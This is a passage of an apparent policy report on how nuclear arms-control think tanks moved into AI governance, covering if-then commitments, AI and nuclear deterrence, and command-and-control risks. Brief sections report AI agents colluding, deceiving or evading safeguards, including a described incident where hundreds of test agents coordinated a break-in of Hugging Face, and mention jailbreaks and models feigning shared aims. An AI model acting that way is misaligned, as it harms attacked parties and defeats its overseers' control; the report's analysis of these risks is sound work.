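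In March 2017 the Carnegie Endowment (2017) announced a wider program on cybersecurity, AI and biotechnology, with Perkovich in charge. Its first director, Katherine Charlet, arrived that summer from the Pentagon, where she had run cyber policy. In *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), the endowment promised new initiatives on AI and biotechnology under her and Perkovich. AI was on Carnegie's agenda more than three years before MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field.

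Nuclear and cyber questions overlap in command and control, because a government that finds an intruder in the computers that carry its warnings and orders may fear that someone is about to disable its weapons. Levite and Perkovich worked on this problem with scholars from Fudan University, the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. The last of these is also NTI's partner in its newer dialogue on AI. One of the Chinese scholars belonged to a center for internet studies, so Levite and Perkovich were probably making new contacts as well as using old ones.

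Marjory Blumenthal, a later director of the technology program, came from the research organization RAND, where she had worked on AI and automated vehicles, according to the OECD's *Marjory Blumenthal* profile. Jon Bateman and Arthur Nelson now run the program. Corey Hinderstein, a vice president, oversees it along with the nuclear and climate programs. Perkovich used to supervise both the technology and nuclear programs, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *George Perkovich* page.

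In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* page listed 14 current staff and eight nonresident scholars. Five of the 14 have AI in their title or description. The others mostly work on biotechnology, disinformation or digital policy, or have general roles. Only Hinderstein's entry mentions anything nuclear.

According to the same page, the program's independence protects it from "industry and government capture", but the page lists no funders, so readers can't use it to check the claim. One known early supporter is the Hewlett Foundation, which was among the funders that gave up nuclear grants. It paid for a free edition of Perkovich and Levite's book on cyber conflict, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Book Launch* (2017).

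### Who does the AI work

Perkovich and Levite come closest to being nuclear specialists who moved into technology work, but neither moved for good, and their main new subject was cyber conflict. They contributed to the AI work by building a technology program that could hire other people to do it. Perkovich stopped being a vice president in 2024, and the Carnegie Endowment's *George Perkovich* page now lists him as Japan Chair for a World Without Nuclear Weapons, in the nuclear program. The Carnegie Endowment's *Ariel (Eli) Levite* page lists him in both the nuclear and technology programs. His articles from 2024 are mostly about Iran's nuclear program and the war in Gaza, though one is about the faulty software update that crashed computers around the world that July. Neither man is on the technology program's staff list.

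Ankit Panda and Tong Zhao still work on nuclear policy and treat AI as a new part of it. As the Endowment's Stanton Senior Fellow, Panda compared AI with the nuclear age for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. In July 2026, Zhao spoke on a panel about AI in nuclear weapon systems alongside Jason Pruet of OpenAI (photograph in Kimball 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). Nuclear scholars rarely had to appear on panels with private companies when governments owned all the relevant technology.

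The Endowment hired most of its other AI writers for their knowledge of AI, China or technology policy. Matt Sheehan lived and worked in China from 2010 to 2016, partly as a newspaper correspondent, and then led research on Chinese technology at the think tank MacroPolo, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Matt Sheehan* page. Scott Singer has an Oxford doctorate in international relations and co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab. Neither biography mentions nuclear work. Sam Winter-Levy had been a doctoral candidate in politics at Princeton, according to ITIF's *Sam Winter-Levy* page, and an editor at Foreign Affairs. Unlike Panda, who started with nuclear weapons, he came to the subject by studying how AI would affect them.

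### If-then commitments

The Endowment's best-known paper on AI is *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, which Holden Karnofsky published in September 2024. Karnofsky had left Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which he co-founded, to become a visiting scholar at the Endowment.

An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model or stops developing it. Karnofsky calls the dangerous ability a tripwire. His main example is a model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines a malicious person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of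 producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

The developer would then need two safeguards. The first must reliably stop even determined users from getting the advice out of the model, which was hard to guarantee because people kept finding "jailbreaks", ways to get a model to break its rules. The second must make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, because anyone who has them can undo the model's training to refuse. A developer without both safeguards shouldn't even store such a model. The same reasoning counts against publishing the weights, but Karnofsky left that question open because he thought public models had large benefits.

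It is hard to tell whether a model has crossed the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give one group of novices a laboratory and the model, and another only the laboratory, then count how many in each made a working weapon. Nobody can run that experiment safely, but testers could substitute a harmless organism that is equally hard to make, or have a human expert play the part of a future model and see where novices need the most help. In 2024, most testers asked the model questions about biology and chemistry, which is much cheaper.

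A low score on a question-and-answer test is good evidence that a model is far from the tripwire, but a high score doesn't show that the model has reached it, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through laboratory work. These tests were already becoming less useful seven months after Karnofsky's paper, when AI beat most of the virologists in the exercise that NTI cites. Karnofsky partly allowed for this by suggesting a buffer, so that the safeguards would take effect when tests showed a model getting close to the tripwire.

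The main political attraction of these commitments is that people who disagree about AI can make the same promise. Someone who expects dangerous models soon gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they will never arrive expects to pay only for the tests. By 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks along these lines, and 16 companies had announced plans to write one. Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to fail in the long run without outside auditors and regulation. He thought formal standards might be ready in as little as two years, but warned that AI might advance faster.

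His suggestion for dealing with rivals is the weakest part of the plan. A company could include an escape clause that let it drop its commitments if a competitor that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. The clause makes the commitments easier to sign, but it also allows them to lapse in a close race, when a company is most tempted to skip safeguards. A state may also leave the Nonproliferation Treaty, but it has to give three months' notice and explain its reasons, which gives other governments time to react. To be comparable, a company's escape clause would need to require at least the same notice and explanation.

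A post on the forum LessWrong, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, objects that if people had written such promises in 2020, they would already have called for a halt. One of its imagined conditions is that an AI model appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims, which the post argues models have now done or nearly done. It concludes that companies should pause, since nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate. Writing with hindsight, its author could choose conditions that models had already met. But the post identifies a weakness in such commitments, because people can move a tripwire as models approach it. Publishing exact thresholds early, as Karnofsky wanted, makes that harder to do unnoticed.

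Karnofsky followed the paper with two more in December 2024. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* proposed six AI abilities that might deserve advance preparation. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* urged companies to treat safety measures as they treat products, by releasing them early and improving them.

Karnofsky disclosed that he had worked on the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and had privately encouraged companies to adopt it. The people he thanked came mostly from METR, Open Philanthropy, the British government's AI Safety Institute and the three companies whose frameworks he described. He has since joined one of those companies, Anthropic, to work on its framework, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page. The Endowment gave the idea a respected publisher outside the industry, but there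 is no sign that its nuclear specialists shaped the idea.

### Whether AI could defeat a second strike

Winter-Levy's work with Nikita Lalwani is much closer to the nuclear program's subject. Lalwani, a nonresident scholar at the Endowment, had been a White House director for technology and national security. In Foreign Affairs they asked whether AI could end mutual assured destruction, in which two countries avoid attacking each other because either could still destroy the other in a retaliatory "second strike". They explained their argument to Luisa Rodriguez in a November 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

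They think the most important question about AI and world power is whether AI can undermine deterrence, rather than how much it helps an economy or conventional forces. According to Rodriguez's summary, AI can't give one country complete dominance as long as its rivals keep a secure second strike. A government racing to build advanced AI has a strong reason to hurry and take risks if it expects the winner to control the world, and less reason if it expects the loser to still have working missile submarines.

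The attacker's task is hard because the defender needs only a few surviving missiles to retaliate. Suppose a country has 100 hidden missiles, and AI lets an attacker find and destroy each of them 99 percent of the time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. The attacker would need 99.9 percent success against each missile to have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all. Assuming independence favors the defender, though, because a cyberattack that cut off the command system could disable many missiles at once. Missile defenses might also stop the few that were launched.

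*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible again. Such a strike could start and finish a war between great powers within hours, leaving the defender at the attacker's mercy. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, accepts that nuclear weapons would hold off a country with superior AI for a while. It argues that the defender could use that time to make its forces harder to destroy, but without comparable AI it would do so too slowly and eventually lose its power.

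Winter-Levy and Lalwani's claim depends on the second strike remaining secure, which their critics doubt, so these replies contradict it less directly than they seem to. The two sides disagree about how large a lead one country could gain and how quickly it could turn better software into working sensors, interceptors and weapons. Building those takes time even if AI designs them, and a defender can also respond with fairly simple measures, such as more launchers and decoys, as soon as it knows of the threat.

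If outsiders can't detect a breakthrough in AI, as Panda suspects, a defender may not know when it has to start adapting and could waste much of the time its weapons gave it.

AI could also make nuclear war more likely even if it never makes a successful first strike possible. Horowitz (2026), writing in the Texas National Security Review, argues that governments confident in their second strike are less likely to build AI into their forces in dangerous ways, while those that fear losing it are more likely to accept systems that can escalate a crisis at machine speed. A weak nuclear power that believed the critics might therefore automate parts of its response, even if they were wrong.

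Horowitz's argument returns to AI in nuclear forces, the subject the Endowment's nuclear fellows know best. The Endowment's nuclear and AI experts work under one vice president, so the Endowment should find it easier than most organizations to close the gap between the two fields that Williams described at NTI.

### China's view of AI risk

Sheehan, of the Endowment's Asia program, and Singer, of its technology program, jointly direct the China AI Initiative. Their work covers China's AI industry, its regulation and talks with the United States. Sheehan discussed Chinese policy with Colville in a September 2024 interview, *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (Colville, 2024). Colville introduced the interview by suggesting that official attitudes might be at a turning point, and wrote that officials were giving AI a higher priority and coming to terms with its "existential capabilities".

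If that is right, it weakens the common argument that limits on American companies would let China race ahead. Some of the ideas were also reaching both countries at the same time. Karnofsky noted in his Carnegie Endowment paper that the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which issued a statement in Beijing in March 2024, had explored commitments similar to his.

A rule that makes a Chinese company delay a model is stronger evidence than a change in what officials say. Officials may take a danger seriously and still decide that falling behind the United States is worse, as American officials might in their position. Sheehan's knowledge of Chinese is particularly useful here because he can compare speeches with the regulations that follow them. The subject resembles old arms control research on what Soviet leaders believed about missile defense, but the Endowment gave it to a former journalist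 and a China scholar.

### California and a new president

The Endowment's most concrete result on AI came from its president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice and Stanford law professor who took over in 2021. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state AI safety bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Cuéllar led the group with Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Singer was lead writer of the group's California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which deals with the most capable AI systems.

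According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Scott Singer* page, the report informed SB-53, described there as the first American law on such systems. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, a step toward the regulation Karnofsky hoped would eventually back up voluntary promises. The claim that the report informed the law is modest, and legislators also had the vetoed bill to work from. Still, neither NTI nor the Federation of American Scientists has claimed a comparable result on AI.

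Nuclear contacts probably had little to do with this success. Cuéllar co-chaired a task force on nuclear proliferation, but he was already well known in California as a judge and law professor. The Endowment also opened an office in Palo Alto under his leadership, and Karnofsky's December papers came out through that office.

Cuéllar's term ended in July 2026. He was to return to Stanford to run a research center and a scholarship program, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which credited him with building its expertise on AI. In June the Carnegie Endowment (2026) named Avril Haines as its eleventh president, starting on September 28. Haines was director of national intelligence from 2021 to 2025 and, earlier, deputy director of the CIA. Her strongest contacts are probably in the Washington agencies that would have to find out whether a rival had secretly built the kind of system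 Panda describes. In the announcement she spoke of "rapid technological change" but did not mention AI or nuclear weapons by name.

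## Two European institutes: SIPRI and the European Leadership Network

Like the Carnegie Endowment, SIPRI in Stockholm has separate programs for AI and nuclear weapons. Its researchers gather data from public sources and write long, heavily footnoted studies. The European Leadership Network (ELN) is made up of former ministers, former officials and younger experts. It takes no formal policy positions, so each brief or commentary it publishes represents only its author's views.

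### SIPRI's workshops on AI and nuclear stability

In June 2020 SIPRI finished a two-year project on AI and nuclear forces, funded by Carnegie Corporation of New York. The project brought AI experts together with nuclear scholars and practitioners at workshops in Sweden, China, Sri Lanka and New York, and published a volume of essays for each of three regions. The first, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), contained the views of 14 Euro-Atlantic experts. The project's participants and authors came from 19 countries and territories, including every nuclear-armed state except North Korea.

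In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020) concluded that the effect of AI would depend on the balance of forces in each region. It could make two well-matched rivals more confident that they would cope in a crisis, but it could also widen the gap between a strong state and a weak one. Even before any system was ready, a government that believed a rival's investment in AI would one day threaten its second strike could respond with more weapons or a riskier posture. Still, they found it hard to imagine AI alone causing nuclear war, and gave at least equal weight to political tension and poor communication.

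They recommended that states learn about the risks, publish more about their plans, work together on AI safety, and agree on limits, such as a ban on fully automated nuclear command and control. They acknowledged the main problem with a ban, which is that inspectors would have to read the code, and no nuclear-armed state is likely to let them. A ban might have to do without verification, as the treaty on biological weapons does. Their technical safeguards are easier to adopt because a state can apply them alone. They recommended that warning systems use more than one type of sensor, with a different pattern-recognition program for each, and that trained people check the results.

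### The October 2025 report

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) returned to the subject in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, with funding from the German foreign ministry. None of the four authors works in SIPRI's AI program. Wilfred Wan directs SIPRI's program on weapons of mass destruction, where Vladislav Chernavskikh is a research assistant. Fei Su works in the China and Asia program. Lora Saalman, now an associate fellow, once directed SIPRI's China program and earned her doctorate at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Vincent Boulanin, lead author of the 2020 report and now director of the AI program, commented on drafts, as did his colleague Jules Palayer.

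The paper is better on what governments and military writers say about AI, including in Chinese, than on how AI systems fail, which reflects its authors' backgrounds. It assesses the risks in three parts, starting with NC3.

AI could give leaders more time by sorting warning data faster. It could also report an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one. Fear of missing a stealthy strike may push a state to automate further, which raises the risk of a false alarm. Someone could also corrupt a model's training data. Another worry, shared by Williams at NTI, is that a person with the final say may defer to the machine, a habit called automation bias.

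Their second concern is the balance between nuclear forces. Like Horowitz, they expect a state that fears losing its second-strike capability to take more risks, for instance by adopting a launch-on-warning posture, which means planning to fire before incoming warheads land. Their most alarming example is from May 2025, when India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, close to Pakistan's nuclear command centers. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues infer that Pakistan has a strong incentive to speed up its response with AI. The adviser had reasons to stress the danger, but a cruise missile fired by a neighbor does leave very little time.

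Finally, AI in non-nuclear weapons can threaten nuclear forces. Like NTI's FutureSafe report, they cite the drone attack on Russian bombers. Ukrainian drones with AI guidance have also damaged Russian early-warning radars. A country without nuclear weapons can now affect the nuclear balance. Nuclear-armed states have been widening their doctrines to cover such attacks. Since November 2024 Russia has claimed the right to use nuclear weapons against a non-nuclear aggressor that has a nuclear-armed backer.

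The paper opens by describing a "rapid integration" of AI into nuclear and related weapon systems, whereas the 2020 report predicted slow and steady integration. The evidence for this change is mixed. The paper cites AI in cruise missiles, drones and the upkeep of American warheads, but acknowledges that nobody has yet directly linked AI to the warning systems that make launch-on-warning possible.

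#### What "human control" covers

Governments find it easiest to agree that people should control decisions on nuclear use. France, Britain and the United States said so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024. But no government has fully explained which steps before the decision must also be under human control. American policy requires a person "in the loop" for every action critical to informing the president's decision, but it is unclear whether that covers a program that ranks satellite alerts by urgency.

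Some non-nuclear states dislike the principle of human control over nuclear use, the one point on which several nuclear powers agreed. In 2023 the United States dropped a sentence on this principle from an international declaration on military AI, because governments whose support it wanted feared that the sentence would make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

#### The proposals

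Su and colleagues want nuclear-armed states to start by telling each other which features of AI they find destabilizing, and to include AI in any fail-safe reviews. The states would then write principles for nuclear uses of AI and back them with technical standards. One model is the European Union's AI Act, which imposes stricter requirements on riskier systems.

They also suggest rules of behavior, modeled on a 1972 agreement that reduced dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships. The rules might cover uncrewed submarines that follow another country's missile submarines. They suggest that states could set up hotlines for incidents involving AI, which might be especially useful to India and Pakistan. They think a new forum for these measures is unrealistic and prefer existing ones, such as the REAIM summits on responsible military AI. They would also use AI to lower nuclear risk,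 for instance by detecting illicit nuclear activity.

Their boldest idea is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which they call a "concrete and easily achievable goal for the near term". That doesn't fit well with their view, a page earlier, that blanket prohibitions are unlikely because states want the advantage. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform able to carry nuclear weapons, which would also restrict the bombers and drones that armed forces want to automate for conventional war. They also don't explain how anyone would check compliance, the problem that the 2020 report had already identified. The hotline is more convincing because it requires no inspection and benefits each side even if the other hides its systems.

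### SIPRI on advanced AI

SIPRI's AI program has moved further from nuclear weapons. In an October 2025 essay for SIPRI, Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that AI agents that are safe individually may be dangerous together. Trading programs reacting to one another contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which cost the American stock market about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Two states' cyber agents might escalate in a similar way if one learned that aggressive attacks worked fastest and the other learned to strike back.

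The essay also warns that large groups of agents might collude, deceive people or get around their developers' safeguards. This risk of losing control over AI does not involve nuclear weapons. AI companies mostly test their own systems, so the essay calls for neutral test environments where agents from different companies can interact, and for norms on how agents should behave toward one another.

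According to the SIPRI essay, agents could then manage only fairly simple tasks, such as booking flights, but this might change quickly. Nine months later, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents all came from one company, so catching this wouldn't have required the cross-company test SIPRI proposed, but the essay was right to treat groups of agents as a separate problem.

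A month after the essay, *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) covered AI that was not built for military use. According to SIPRI, Boulanin also spoke about AI agents at the third REAIM summit, which Spain hosted in February 2026.

### Alice Saltini's brief

ELN's fullest recent work on AI in nuclear forces is Saltini's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025). Saltini had been a policy fellow at ELN and by then was a nonresident expert on AI at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. She moved into AI from the nuclear field, having studied Russian affairs and nonproliferation and worked for the international body that is preparing to verify compliance with the nuclear test ban.

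Saltini contrasts today's language and image models with the programs that nuclear command systems have used since the Cold War. The older programs follow fixed rules and are reliable as long as events stay within those rules. The newer models learn patterns from data, and she finds four faults in them. They can be confidently wrong; nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer; they give hackers new ways to attack, such as tampering with the data; and their aims may not match their users'. In a simulation with five language models, one model's output gave a desire for peace as the reason for its move toward nuclear war. Saltini notes that the researchers used the models as released, and that more training would probably change this behavior.

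She then proposes judging each use of AI by three factors:

- the strengths and faults of the particular model
- its place in the command system, or in another system that feeds it
- how much human control and backup there is

For example, a model that searches satellite images for signs of an attack would be very risky if it were the only source and nobody could check it. The same model might be useful alongside other sensors, once its developers had largely dealt with false detections and hacking. Austin Long's division of command and control by function covers only the second factor, so Saltini's method is an improvement. It explains why two countries could face very different risks from using AI for the same job.

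Saltini hopes the method will help "quantify" risk and set thresholds beyond which states shouldn't use AI, but she gives no scale for any of the factors, so it is still more of a checklist than a measurement. Her basic threshold is that no failure of AI should lead to catastrophe. Governments would readily agree to that but disagree about whether a given system met it.

She recommends that the European Union lead international discussion of AI in nuclear forces, starting with a task force before the next REAIM summit. She also wants it to raise the subject in meetings on the Nonproliferation Treaty and fund research on high-risk uses. She thinks the EU is well placed to lead because it passed the first comprehensive AI law. But the AI Act exempts military uses, and France is the only EU member with nuclear weapons. The treaty meetings are a more natural place for the EU to act, since most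 of its members attend as non-nuclear states with a direct interest in the risks. In April 2025 the Stockholm Initiative, a group of non-nuclear states from several continents, submitted a paper on emerging technologies to a preparatory meeting.

### The case for nuclear experts in AI governance

Writing for ELN two months after Saltini's brief, Jones made the broader argument that nuclear experts should help govern advanced AI as a whole. He thinks they know how to manage escalation and uncertainty, build norms between rivals, and design institutions and verification tools. He suggests that they teach AI companies about nuclear danger, help improve their safety frameworks, and invite their staff to workshops and Track II dialogues. He also thinks people designing AI export controls could learn from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which governments coordinate their rules on selling nuclear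 technology.

Experience of talks between rivals probably transfers best to AI. People who have spent years talking with Russian or Chinese officials know how to keep a conversation going when trust is low, whatever the technology. But talks about AI would need new participants. A Soviet scientist might pass an argument on to the leadership that controlled the missiles, whereas an AI company decides for itself what to build. Jones's idea of inviting the companies partly addresses this, though he doesn't ask why a company would change its plans because of a workshop.

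Knowledge of nuclear danger has narrower uses. The safety frameworks also cover biological and chemical weapons, which a missile analyst isn't an expert on. Even on nuclear weapons, a company may prefer a partner with access to classified information. Su and colleagues mention that Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration to develop a program that spots harmful nuclear conversations. A think tank working from public sources couldn't have told Anthropic which details were dangerous.

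Nuclear export controls are a weaker model for AI than Jones suggests. The comparison works for advanced chips, which are physical goods from a few suppliers, but not for a trained model, which is a file that anyone who obtains it can copy. Jones acknowledges in general terms that AI is harder to contain, but he doesn't return to the point when he recommends the Suppliers Group.

He also credits nuclear governance with preventing any further use of nuclear weapons since 1945. Deterrence and luck played a part too, though nobody can say how much each contributed. He admits that catastrophic events helped bring about nuclear diplomacy. After Hiroshima, every government knew what the bomb did, but no comparable event has settled the argument about advanced AI.

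The most important gap is loss of control, which Jones mentions only as a way that nuclear weapons might go off by accident. Arms control assumes that each government can make its own forces follow an agreement. If a company can't be sure its AI system will follow instructions, an agreement doesn't solve the problem, and nuclear experts have no special knowledge of how to fix the system.

ELN's later work has stayed closer to nuclear forces. Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) responds to a July 2026 meeting of Nobel laureates and others that called for a treaty against reckless use of AI in nuclear command systems. He expects a treaty to take years and wants governments to protect decision time now by lowering the alert level of their weapons, testing hotlines and announcing exercises that involve autonomous systems. At a minimum, he says, leaders must know when AI has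 produced an assessment, be able to question it, and have the time and authority to ignore it. He cites the OpenAI breach, then thought to involve a single agent, as a reason to put barriers between AI tools and sensitive functions. ELN is also a partner with American groups in the Firebreaks project.

### Who pays and who listens

The European Union financed Saltini's brief through its Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, which promotes a network of European think tanks on these subjects. She wrote it for one of the consortium's seminars, and the EU's diplomatic service gave permission to republish it. All three of its recommendations are addressed to the EU. This arrangement gave her a more direct route to officials than most authors get, but also a reason to find a large role for the EU. Her call for more research would also bring work to think tanks like those in the network.

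SIPRI's AI publications have had a wider range of sponsors. Carnegie was again one of them, for *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Chernavskikh and Palayer, 2025).

| SIPRI publication | Funder | Authors' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Boulanin and colleagues, 2020, on nuclear stability | Carnegie Corporation of New York | AI, nuclear and China (by their later posts) |
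| Chernavskikh and Palayer, June 2025, on escalation | Carnegie Corporation of New York | Nuclear and AI |
| Su and colleagues, October 2025, on governance | German foreign ministry | Nuclear and China |
| SIPRI essay, October 2025, on AI agents | Cooperative AI Foundation | AI and military spending |
| Boulanin and colleagues, November 2025, on civilian AI | European Union | Mainly AI |

The subjects match the funders' interests fairly closely. Carnegie and the German foreign ministry paid for work on nuclear forces, while a sponsor concerned with how AI systems cooperate paid for the essay on agents. All five were project grants or contracts.

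SIPRI reaches officials mainly through international meetings. According to Boulanin and Palayer, it worked on civilian AI with the UN's disarmament office. In 2019 it released its first volume of essays just before diplomats met at the UN on the Nonproliferation Treaty. Its board chair, Stefan Löfven, is a former Swedish prime minister. Its reputation as a neutral source probably also helped it bring Indians and Pakistanis, or Chinese and Americans, into the same project.

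ELN's members should be able to reach ministers and ambassadors in person, but those conversations leave little public record. The best-documented route for its AI work is the EU seminar, which Saltini could join as a researcher without relying on a former minister's contacts.

The two organizations also share authors. Su and a SIPRI colleague, Jingdong Yuan, wrote a study of Chinese thinking on AI and nuclear forces that ELN published in 2023. Saltini relies on SIPRI's 2020 report, and Su and colleagues cite Saltini several times. When officials hear the same advice from both organizations, they are hearing the view of one small circle of specialists.

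## The Arms Control Association, the Stimson Center and other small US groups

The Arms Control Association has worked in Washington since 1971 and has published its journal, *Arms Control Today*, since 1974. It has ten staff and an annual budget of around $1.6 million, according to its *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026). NTI's FutureSafe program alone cost more than half that amount in 2025.

The Arms Control Association has ten employees, too few to add a separate AI team as the Carnegie Endowment and SIPRI did. Five run the office or produce the journal, and a sixth works for the Physicists Coalition, which the Association now hosts. The executive director, Daryl Kimball, and three colleagues cover Iran, North Korea, the Nonproliferation Treaty, nuclear testing and the American arsenal. Nobody on the June 2026 staff list has AI in their job title. The Association put new technologies, including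 AI, last among its six aims, and none of the three panels at that month's annual meeting was about AI.

### What Firebreaks should produce

Most of the Association's AI work is connected to Firebreaks, a joint project on AI in nuclear operations. Carnegie Corporation of New York is funding it with a 24-month, $500,000 grant from its technology round. If the Association kept the whole grant, it would receive $250,000 a year, about 16 percent of its budget. An equal split among the three partners would give it about $83,000 a year, or 5 percent, probably less than the cost of one full-time analyst. Neither Carnegie nor the partners' project pages give the actual split.

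The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes the project most fully. The partners argue that researchers have spent a decade describing how AI could make a crisis escalate, while specific remedies have been "tentative and scattershot". Outsiders find it hard to write rules because military uses of AI are new and armed forces keep nuclear operations secret. Most of the nuclear policy community has concentrated on keeping a human in the loop. In 2024 Congress declared that AI must not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The partners consider this requirement necessary but too abstract to prevent every kind of accident.

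They plan to work in three steps. Specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations will first list specific measures. The partners will then test these for the United States, partly through tabletop exercises. Finally, experts on other countries' nuclear forces will judge whether the measures would work there too. ELN joins mainly for the third step, because it can find such experts through its European network.

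The last step could change the options considerably. For example, a rule that AI must have no connection to launch systems would require little of the United States if no such connection exists. The rule might matter more to Russia if Russia ever used AI to interpret the signals that feed Perimetr, its semi-automated launch system.

Carnegie's board approved the 24-month grant on September 11, 2025, so it should end around September 2027. The project pages give no dates for the menu or the exercises. The Association marked the midpoint with a public briefing at the National Press Club on September 11, 2026. In November 2026 its journal published *AI and Nuclear Command*, subtitled "Making Human Control Operational". The topic is close to the project's purpose, but the journal also publishes outside contributors, so the feature may not be a result of the project.

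### Kimball's proposals

Until the menu appears, the best guide to the Association's thinking is Kimball's July 2026 speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*. He credited the research of Xiaodon Liang, who coordinates Firebreaks, and Michael Klare, a senior visiting fellow.

Kimball uses "firebreaks" to mean automatic barriers inside a command system that prevent it from using nuclear weapons or escalating without human approval. The Federation of American Scientists uses the word for a requirement for new testing and permission before an AI program takes on a new job. As one example, Kimball says AI that assists early warning should have no physical connection to the authority to launch. Kimball also says armed forces should not use AI to choose targets, either for war plans made in advance or for "adaptive" targeting after someone has used a nuclear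 weapon.

The first barrier would still leave a president exposed to misleading warnings, which NTI's FutureSafe report identified as a weakness of keeping a human in the loop. The ban on choosing targets goes further, because it would also limit the advice that reaches a commander, but it would be hard to apply. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's analysis of large streams of data. A program that searches satellite images for missile launchers doesn't choose targets, but planners will add what it finds to their target list and leave off what it misses. To be usable, the ban would have to specify where analysis ends and targeting begins.

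Neither barrier deals with another danger Kimball lists, which comes from the Pentagon's plan to connect its conventional and nuclear command systems. An adversary that hacked the conventional part during a conventional war might then seem to be attacking the nuclear part too. Mistakes in software written for conventional weapons could also spread to nuclear ones.

Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly to a standing group of government experts on their use of AI. In his September 2026 editorial, he added independent audits but did not suggest who would carry them out. States that won't let inspectors read their code are unlikely to welcome auditors. Reporting is more realistic. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 had already urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies on human control of AI in their command systems, and a government can write a report without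 showing anyone its software, though it can also leave out whatever it likes.

Kimball's proposal on alert levels would reduce the danger from faulty AI without requiring any knowledge of AI or tests of models. He has long opposed plans for rapid nuclear retaliation, and AI adds a reason to oppose them. Commanders find AI attractive partly because it is fast, and a country that didn't plan to retaliate within minutes would have less need of that speed.

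### Who the partners are

Carnegie and the project's own pages give different partners.

| Source | Date | Partners of the Arms Control Association |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie's list of board-approved grants | September 2025 | None named ("joint project") |
| Carnegie's announcement of the technology round | October 14, 2025 | ELN and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA) |
| Project pages of the Association and ELN | Undated | ELN and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab |

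The project pages are better evidence because the organizations doing the work wrote them, and the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* matches ELN's version. The partners are therefore the Association, ELN and the Berkeley lab, which is part of the University of California.

CARMA probably lost its place when a researcher changed jobs. CARMA's *our team* page lists Daniel Kroth as a senior researcher. Two weeks after announcing the grants, Carnegie published *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), an interview with the winners. Kroth appears in it with Liang and Julia Berghofer of ELN, and is identified as a research scholar at the Berkeley lab. Firebreaks is the only one of the seven grants with a link to Berkeley, so he was presumably interviewed about that project. Nobody has publicly explained the change.

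It may have affected what the project knows about AI. CARMA is an AI safety organization whose *about us* page describes its mission as lowering the risks from "transformative AI". Its founder, Richard Mallah, has worked in machine learning for more than twenty years and works part-time for the Future of Life Institute. Another of its researchers contributed to an International Atomic Energy Agency study of how advanced AI might disrupt the response to a nuclear emergency.

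Kroth's background is in security policy. He has held a post at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and wrote his master's thesis on how new technologies might entangle nuclear and conventional forces. This background is very relevant to Kimball's worry about shared command systems, but it isn't training in how AI models fail. The project pages don't name the other scholars involved, so the lab may also be supplying engineers.

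Carnegie approved a separate $500,000 in core support for the Berkeley lab on the same day as the Firebreaks grant, so the lab can put more time into the project than its share of the grant would fund. The lab's founder, Andrew Reddie, was also the senior adviser on the Federation of American Scientists' AI project. Two of the nuclear organizations that took up AI have therefore relied on the same small lab.

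### Why a small group needs a partner

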